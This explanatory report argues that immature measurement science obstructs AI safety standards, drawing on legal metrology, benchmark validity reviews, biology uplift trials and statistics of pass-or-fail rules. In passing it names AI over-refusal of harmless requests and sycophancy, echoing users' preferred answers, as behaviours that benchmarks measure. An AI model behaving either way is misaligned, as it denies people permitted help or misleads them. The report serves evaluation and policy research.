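# Immature measurement science as an obstacle to AI safety standards

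## What a safety standard needs from measurement

AI safety standards are technical documents that set out how companies should build, test and manage AI systems to keep them from causing serious harm. Some standards cover only how a company works. Others require a result from the system itself, so someone has to measure the system to check that it complies. Researchers still disagree about how to measure many properties of AI systems, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack and the tendency to deceive users, and sometimes about what they are measuring. Experts therefore also disagree about whether to write standards that require measured results now or to wait.

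### Four kinds of standard

The Croatian Standards Institute's *Concepts, terms, definitions* defines a standard in the usual way, as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The institute says that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, and that a document with technical requirements should, where appropriate, include a procedure for checking whether a product meets them. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains legal force when a regulation refers to it or includes its content.

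Standards differ in what they specify, as HZN's *Types of standards* shows, and four kinds matter for AI. A vocabulary standard defines terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published one for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022.

A process standard sets out what an organization must do. For example, a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks, keeps records and audits itself. An outside auditor can check most of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running a model.

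A test-method standard specifies how to carry out a measurement but not what result is good enough. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) does this for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes, such as harmful and harmless messages. The evaluator chooses the task, specifies the metrics, runs the evaluation, collects the outputs and calculates the results. Among other rules, an evaluator comparing several models must test them all on the same data, which must not overlap with their training data. A broader draft, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, reached formal registration in May 2026 and will replace TS 4213.

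A performance standard sets a result that the system must reach. For example, China's national standard on the security of generative AI services sets minimum pass rates on banks of test questions. Such a standard depends on the other kinds, because a pass rate is meaningless until people agree on the terms and the test.

### From a clause to a certificate

Weighing goods for sale shows what it takes to get from a written requirement to a decision. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) is an intergovernmental body that harmonizes countries' rules on measuring instruments. Its reference guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 g with a standard 1 kg weight on it.

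This clause names a specific property, the scale's error at a load of 1 kg. "Scales must be accurate" would be too vague, because a scale can be accurate at 1 kg but not at 10 kg, and two honest inspectors could test different loads and reach opposite verdicts. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves much of the work of specifying these properties to the standards meant to support it.

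Next comes the metric, the quantity that the inspector will report. For a single scale it is simply grams of error. For bags of flour it takes more thought, since "1 kg" on the label could be a promise about every bag or about the average bag. The UK government's guide *Weights and measures* lets packers choose. Either no bag may fall short, or the batch must satisfy three rules at once. For a 1 kg bag, where the tolerable error is 15 g, those rules work out as follows:

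- the bags must weigh at least 1,000 g on average
- only a small number may weigh less than 985 g (in general no more than 2.5%, according to Pembrokeshire County Council's *Packaged goods*)
- no bag may weigh less than 970 g.

If the law regulated only the average weight, a packer could offset very light bags with heavy ones. If it specified no metric, each packer would pick the one that made its bags look best.

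The inspector then needs a test procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement laboratory, describes the American one in *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* Inspectors load the scale with 1-, 2- and 5-pound weights up to its full capacity, usually 30 pounds, and use smaller weights to check light loads. In British law, the clause *Duty to comply with the three packers' rules* makes a "reference test" decisive for the first two rules on packaged goods. Without a common procedure, the verdict on a scale or a batch would depend on who checked it.

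No measurement is exact, so the fourth link is uncertainty. Suppose that the display shows 1,000.4 g, which is inside the limit, and that the inspector's standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the values that the true figure could reasonably have) is 0.08 g. If those values follow a bell curve, OIML's formula gives the probability that the scale conforms:

p = Φ((T − y) / u) = Φ((1,000.5 − 1,000.4) / 0.08) = Φ(1.25) ≈ 0.89

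Here T is the upper limit, y is the reading, u is the standard uncertainty, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The lower limit is too far away to matter. So there is roughly an 11% chance that this scale breaks the rule even though its reading is within the limits. The inspector could not tell whether a margin of 0.1 g was ample or negligible without knowing the uncertainty.

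To deal with that doubt, OIML separates the tolerance limit, which bounds the true value, from the acceptance limit, which bounds the reading. The simplest choice is to make them equal. Our scale then passes, but a decision based on a reading right at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrong. Legal metrologists have kept the doubt small by requiring that twice the standard uncertainty not exceed a third of the permitted error. In our example, twice the standard uncertainty is 0.16 g and a third of the permitted error is 0.167 g, so the inspector's equipment is just good enough.

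A stricter choice is to move the acceptance limit inward by twice the standard uncertainty, to 1,000.34 g. The probability that an accepted scale is really outside the tolerance is then at most 2.3%, and our scale fails. An authority that wants clear evidence before it punishes anyone can instead move the limit outward. OIML treats the choice of both limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scale.

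Finally, a standard needs a decision rule, which states how to turn an uncertain result into a pass or a fail. The rule has to be set before the measurement, or the shopkeeper and the inspector will argue over every borderline reading. If the scale passes, the inspector puts a dated seal on it and comes back later to test it again. All this checking is called conformity assessment, whether the maker or a third party does it.

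OIML limits the whole scheme to items with a single measurable property, defined in enough detail to have essentially one true value. Mass measured on a scale easily meets that condition.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Arguments about AI tests often use terms from metrology and psychology, including construct and validity. A construct is a property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the test score as a measure of that construct.

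Weighing frozen shrimp shows why validity matters. Buyers want to pay for shrimp, but the packet also contains ice, so inspectors thaw random packets before weighing them, as NIST describes. An inspector who skipped the thawing could use a perfect scale and get the same figure every time, but that figure would include the weight of the ice.

Nobody observes mass or length directly. In an example from OIML, an engineer infers the length of a steel block from a micrometer reading, correcting for temperature and instrument error. The engineer can rely on this inference because it rests on a physical model that everybody accepts. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that capability, interpretability and risk in AI are closer to the traits that psychologists study, such as intelligence or extraversion. Researchers infer these properties from indirect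 signs, and the properties overlap or lack a clear definition.

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the same test under the same conditions, as when one inspector weighs a packet twice in a minute. Reproducibility is agreement when different teams run the test with their own equipment. An inspector whose weights have worn down will keep getting the same wrong answer, and the error will show only when a colleague uses other weights. Metrologists therefore estimate both repeatability and reproducibility by experiment. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* describes the basic design, in which several laboratories apply the same method and the organizers compare the scatter within each laboratory with the scatter between them.

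Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to what was measured, given the result. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) gives the formal definition in its vocabulary entry *measurement uncertainty*. It covers random scatter as well as errors that push every reading the same way, such as those caused by worn weights.

Traceability protects inspectors from worn weights. According to JCGM's *metrological traceability*, a result is traceable when a documented and unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. In the chain NIST describes for a shop scale, state laboratories compare the inspector's weights with their own working weights, calibrate the working weights against reference weights from NIST, and periodically take the reference weights back to NIST for comparison with the official kilogram. Each comparison adds a little uncertainty.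 Besides physical objects, JCGM accepts a measurement procedure or the definition of a unit as a reference, and a procedure is the more natural candidate for software.

### How evaluators test AI systems

Evaluators of AI systems have several instruments, and these do not all produce the same sort of result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. The evaluator runs the model on every item. A program, a person or another model then marks the outputs, and the score is usually the share that is correct. The choice of metric matters. If 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99%, since ISO/IEC defines accuracy as correctly classified samples divided by all samples. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it catches, is zero.

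Older benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, a single run of HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialized chips for the open ones.

In an agent test, the model has to complete a task that takes many steps. The evaluator gives it a goal and some tools, perhaps a command line on an isolated computer. The goal might be to break into a deliberately weak server and retrieve a hidden file. A program or a person then checks whether the model found the file, and the result is a success rate over many tasks or repeated attempts. That rate depends on the model's tools, instructions and available time as well as on the model itself.

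In a red-team exercise, people, sometimes with the help of other models, play the attacker and try to make a system do what it should not, such as give instructions for a weapon. They may report the share of attacks that succeeded, but often the main product is a list of weaknesses and an expert judgement of how serious they are. A short list may mean that the system is safe or that the team stopped looking too soon. Weidinger and colleagues think that red-teaming and case-by-case audits still fall far short of a systematic assessment.

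In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the AI system and the other only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and set both the same task. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do, with a margin of error that depends largely on the number of volunteers. This method comes closest to answering the question that worries governments, whether a model would make a dangerous person more capable, but it is slow and needs many people. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, lists reproducible methods for such experiments, for example on biological laboratory work, among the field's open questions.

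A clause might require that a model give novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. As with the scale, whoever writes the clause would have to define meaningful help, choose a score to represent it, fix the test and the tools the model may use, estimate the uncertainty, set a limit, and decide whether a result too close to the limit to be certain counts as a pass. Keller and colleagues write that many current evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. This report examines the claim that a requirement without a validated measure either cannot be checked or is checked with a number that means little.

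## Whether a test measures the property a standard names

A test's construct validity is how well it measures the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) ties construct validity to the claims that people base on a benchmark score. The claim is therefore what is valid or invalid, and one test can support some claims but not others. A high score on a set of virology questions may be good evidence that a model knows virology but poor evidence that it would help a beginner grow a virus. If a standard limits how much a model may help beginners, someone has to show that the score is evidence of that help.

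An AI test can be accurate and repeatable without being valid. For example, one item in BBQ, a common benchmark for social bias, says that Maria and John went to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A program can mark thousands of such answers without a mistake, and a second run can give nearly the same score. But as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly.

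Realism is also separate from validity, though it counts as evidence of it. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, biology benchmarks built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. That is a reason to doubt those benchmarks, but an artificial test can still be valid. For example, an optician's letter chart looks like nothing on a road, but an examiner can use it to judge fairly well whether a driver can read a sign.

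### From a phrase to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology. The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs of the property and how they combine. The instrument is the procedure that turns this definition into data, such as a question set with its scoring rules. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

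Suppose a standard forbids a model from giving "meaningful help to a novice seeking a biological weapon". The background concept is broad. "Help" could mean explaining a method, choosing materials, working out why an experiment failed or finding a supplier, and a "novice" could be a philosophy student or a chemist.

To systematize the concept, the drafters have to make choices that experiments can't settle, such as what to compare a model with. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. The small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Reflection's new model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3, because Reflection wanted to know how much risk the release would add. A new model could be far more helpful than the internet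 alone but no more helpful than its rivals, so it could fail a standard that used the first comparison and pass one that used the second.

The drafters also have to say which kind of work counts. Hong and colleagues had novices work in a real laboratory. Reflection's participants wrote a plan, which the company checked against 14 indicators but nobody tried out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two uses of the term "uplift", neither of which specifies which tasks count. Safety researchers use it for an increase in human capability that results from access to AI, and researchers who study human performance use it for a measurable increase in performance or output.

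Suppose the drafters define the property as the increase, compared with internet access alone, in the share of novices who complete three core laboratory tasks for producing a virus within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues used a similar main outcome, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The instrument is then the laboratory, the task instructions, the success criteria and the assessors, who did not know which group a sample came from. The measurements are the two groups' completion rates. Details of the instrument can change the result. For example, the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group.

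Wallach and colleagues separate the levels so that people can tell what they disagree about. A virologist or a security official can then dispute the comparison group without reading any code, and a statistician can dispute the success criteria without taking a position on terrorism. In machine learning, they argue, researchers often go directly from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the scoring rules. A standards committee that adopts such a benchmark also adopts that implicit definition.

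The scheme ends with a check on validity, for which Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. Applied to the weapons clause, they come to this:

- face validity: the test looks reasonable to people who know the subject
- content validity: it covers the important parts of the concept (the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory)
- convergent validity: it agrees with other validated tests of the same thing
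- discriminant validity: it differs from tests of other things, such as general knowledge
- hypothesis validity: it confirms what is already known, for example that trained biologists outperform beginners
- predictive validity: it predicts related events outside the test
- consequential validity: using the test has acceptable effects.

### How often developers check

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this evidence benchmark developers supply. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then reviewed 522 papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

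The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. Two people coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, so the decimal places in the results deserve little weight.

About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which target properties such as "harmlessness", were a typical case. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their items from readily available data, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, a mathematics exam written for pupils without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.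 Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only risks that the developers had defined in advance, and 68% used single exchanges with the model. Only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Just 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

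The reviewers describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. A developer first replaces an abstract idea with a set of prompts, then replaces the model's answers with a number. A drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that users suffer half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

A benchmark based on legal categories can still fail to measure the property a standard names. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine as a case study, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies, so it covers regulators' concerns unusually well. But its main metric is the share of prompts a model refuses in single exchanges, and another model wrote most of those prompts. A company could report this score under the headings of the EU's AI Act without knowing how often its users come to harm.

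The two reviews show that a committee looking for a ready-made test will often have to validate it themselves. They do not show that most benchmarks are invalid. A test may work well even if its developers never checked, and Bean and colleagues' sample stops in 2024.

### Safety scores that follow capability

One available check is to see which other scores a safety score moves with. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this with the models of that time. They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table B, standardized each column, and found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most, the first principal component. The capability score of model i is then

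capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where PC₁ holds the weights. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The researchers then correlated the models' ranks on it with their ranks on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
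| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Three sets of jailbreak attacks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

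Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a company can present a bigger model as a safer one. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

A test's scores may correlate highly with capability because the test measures capability under another name, or because more capable models really are better at what the test is meant to measure. Correlations across models cannot show which explanation is right. In both cases, any sufficiently capable model would reach a pass mark on the test, whether or not its developer had done any work on safety. A high correlation is not a defect in WMDP, however, because the dangerous knowledge it tests for is itself a capability.

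Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows how the metric alone can change what a test measures. The Brier score, a common metric where lower is better, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = E[(P − C)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here C is the stated confidence, P is the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, and E is the average over all answers. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is about four times worse, at 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores, against 0.20 for a metric built on the first term alone. A standard that required "calibrated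 confidence" and specified the Brier score would mostly reward accuracy.

In 2026, Desai and colleagues ran a broader check with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped benchmarks with similar aims and tested whether those in each group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

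Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had earlier found that scores on the BBQ questions with a definite answer correlated with capability at 0.77. Even so, Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

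The tests may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several unrelated things, not because the tests are bad. The Apgar score for newborns similarly adds up five signs that need not occur together. If "bias" does cover several things, a clause that required low bias but let the company choose the benchmark would also let it choose which kind of bias to report.

Narrow definitions seem to help tests measure what they name. Developers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks cannot detect. Desai and colleagues found that models with high refusal scores tended to do badly on over-refusal, as the designers intended. The two kinds of test may just measure opposite ends of one scale from lax to cautious. Both would still be useful in a standard, since setting limits on both would stop a company from passing with a model that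 refuses everything.

### Biology scores and help in the laboratory

Comparing tests with one another cannot show that any of them predicts what happens outside the tests. For biological weapons, the trial by Hong and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find out. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

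They had picked these models for their results on biology benchmarks. On one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. If such scores predicted practical help, the group with models should have done much better than the group without. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the group with models to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the other group.

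Four people (5.2%) succeeded with models and five (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were signs that models helped along the way. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis done after the fact that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

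Models with expert-level benchmark scores did not greatly increase the number of novices who finished. But the trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a standard had defined "meaningful help" as a doubling of the success rate, this eight-week laboratory trial would not have settled whether the models provided it.

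The trial also does not show that benchmark scores are unrelated to how much a model helps people. Participants could switch freely among several strong models, so the trial gives only one comparison for a whole generation of models. To learn whether higher-scoring models help more, researchers would need to repeat the trial with models whose scores differ.

Another study of the same generation of models had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. Both studies measured "uplift" for novices, and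 a company could cite either one unless the standard specified the kind of work.

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that manual skill, which no chatbot can pass on, explains only part of the difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and conversations for the cloning task, in which they had to assemble pieces of DNA. In the original data, 56 people in the group with models appeared to have chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41%. Choosing the pieces was a purely computational job, and the models had often given bad advice.

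Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the strongest model in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, still scored only 30.6% overall on designing cloning experiments, and its failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. It would again take a laboratory trial to find out whether that level is enough to help a beginner.

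### When a proxy is enough

Wallach and colleagues report a common objection, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". The objection has some merit, since even a shop scale measures mass indirectly. A standard can use a proxy if someone has checked how the proxy relates to the property and keeps checking, as inspectors do when they test scales with known weights.

Some proxies need less than that, because they only have to rule out a risk, not confirm one. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial makes this point in a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026). When models did worse than experts on biology questions, companies could use the benchmarks to help rule out serious risk, on the reasoning that a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much of an adviser, even if answering them does not make it a good one. A mediocre adviser may still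 help someone who knows nothing, but the screen was inexpensive and reasonable, and a standard could have used it to exempt weak models from further testing. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the screen no longer exempts the most capable models.

The post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each new model between trials. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year, which is a bigger obstacle than its $1.9 million cost. That cost falls between the estimates for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The plan also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which isn't true for a model whose weights anyone can download. Smaller checks are also possible. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers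 checked one computer-based task, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, by having a robot carry out a model's instructions with real DNA.

A validated proxy may stop being valid once a standard depends on it, because companies then have a reason to raise the score by any available means. Ren and colleagues found that advice from a benchmark's developers gives little protection. BBQ's developers included questions with definite answers for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but prominent companies reported results on them as a measure of safety. Evidence that a proxy is valid therefore has to come partly from models built after the standard took effect.

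Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, but they ask for more when the stakes are higher. Tests for biological weapons risk also require a further inference, because uplift is itself a proxy for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That figure is a judgement, and any limit on uplift would have to rest on a similar one.

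A committee without validation evidence can still write an accurate clause by naming what the test measures. For example, an inspector can check the requirement that "the model refuses at least 95% of the prompts in this set." Claiming that the same result shows the model gives "no meaningful help to novices" would require a validation study, and nobody has yet published one for current models.

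## How uncertain scores affect pass-or-fail rules

Suppose a standard requires a system to get at least 80% of test items right. A laboratory runs the system once on 200 items and counts 166 correct answers, or 83%. The system appears to pass, as the shop scale did with a reading of 1,000.4 g, but another 200 items of the same kind would have given a different score. The laboratory needs to know how much the score varies between such sets of items before it can certify the system.

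### How far one laboratory's score can move

The usual measure is the standard error, the standard deviation that the score would have over many repetitions with fresh items. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.83 × 0.17 / 200) ≈ 0.027

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 78% to 88%. Part of it lies below 80%, so the laboratory has not shown that the system conforms. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% would get 166 or more right about one time in six.

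This standard error combines two sources of variation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A laboratory can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but this does not reduce data noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

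Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a model's score varies when the same test is repeated. They tested three open models on the same 500 programming tasks, with two sets of tools and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in one setup but scored 28.8% in its worst run, so it could have failed a 30% requirement that it met on average. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in how servers process requests were enough to change what the model did in a run.

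The formula can also understate the uncertainty, most obviously in small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true success rate were certain to be 100%. Many specialized safety tests have fewer than a few hundred items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that error bars calculated this way are usually far too small for tests of that size, and recommend other methods.

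Related questions cause a bigger error. If ten questions are variants of one scenario, a model that misunderstands the scenario may get all ten wrong, so they carry less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages was three times what the simple formula gave. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an experiment with school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time.

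Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. If our 200 items were 20 scenarios in 10 versions each, and ρ were 0.74 as in Qiu's mathematics problems, the factor would be 2.8 and the interval would run from about 69% to 97%. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04, which would barely widen the interval. A committee can estimate ρ before it fixes the size of a test. From the published results of ten earlier systems, Qiu predicted the extra spread for a typical new one to within 3%, provided that the tasks came from at least two projects.

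Errors by the grader are different because they can push every score the same way. Many laboratories use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, then, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains, a system with true accuracy θ gets on average the score

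p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If a judge accepts 98% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy of 78% would score 83%. Testing it on more items would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong figure.

To correct the score, the laboratory has people grade a sample of the answers, estimates q₁ and q₀ from it, and solves the equation for θ. The correction divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, here 0.68, which makes the standard error about one and a half times as large, before adding any uncertainty in q₁ and q₀. A judge may also make different errors with different models. Fiedler measured q₁ + q₀ − 1 for one judge on biology questions and got 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, which is barely better than guessing. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models confidently ranked the worse one higher. According to *How to Correctly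 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluators who use model judges typically report the raw score without an interval.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong decision

Even in the simplest case, with unrelated items and a perfect grader, the interval of 78% to 88% has to be converted into a pass or a fail. OIML's guide notes that if a 95% interval lies entirely within the permitted range, the object being tested has at least a 95% probability of conforming. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict depends on the decision rule.

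Under simple acceptance, any score of 80% or more passes. Using the formula for the shop scale, the probability that our system conforms is Φ(0.03 / 0.027), or about 87%. A stricter committee could demand that the score exceed 80% by a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to 95% confidence when only a shortfall matters. The system would then need about 169 correct answers (170 by an exact calculation), so the system's 166 would fail. OIML calls this guarded acceptance. In guarded rejection, the limit moves the other way. OIML's example is speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

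The following table shows how each rule would affect two systems, one slightly below the requirement and one well above it, on a test of 200 unrelated items.

| Decision rule | Correct answers needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 78% passes | Chance that a system with a true rate of 85% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded rejection | 150 | 87% | under 0.1% |
| Simple acceptance | 160 | 28% | 2% |
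| Guarded acceptance | 169 | about 1% | 38% |

Metrologists call the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and that of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people who usually bear the consequences. Guarded acceptance puts most of the risk on the company, and guarded rejection puts most of it on the public. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. This arrangement is harder to justify for an AI system that could help someone carry out an attack than for ball bearings, because the victims of an attack would not have agreed to share the risk.

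OIML gives the example of a factory where 10% of resistors fail to conform. With a narrow guard band, only about 1% of the resistors that pass inspection are non-conforming. The factory rejects 16 of every 100 resistors, and 7 of those 16 are good. It can calculate these figures because it has measured a large sample and knows how its output varies. A regulator that sees a handful of new AI models a year, each built differently, has no comparable record. It can limit the risk for a model with a given true rate, as in the table, but it can't say what share of certified models will be bad.

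Moving the pass mark reduces the risk of either a wrong pass or a wrong failure while increasing the other, whereas a more precise test reduces both. With about 425 unrelated items instead of 200, a score of 83% would pass even under guarded acceptance. The pass rates in China's standard for generative AI raise the same question of how many test items are needed to support them.

### Showing that a capability is absent

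For a dangerous capability the requirement is reversed, and a high score is bad. Suppose that a standard allows a model to succeed in at most 1% of attempts at some cyberattack, and that the model fails all 100 attempts in a test. The standard error formula gives zero, which is useless here. The laboratory can instead ask how high the true rate p could be if there was still a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

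(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The model may therefore succeed in up to about 3% of attempts, three times the limit. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n when n is more than 30. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters just as much when a laboratory reports that a model could not do something.

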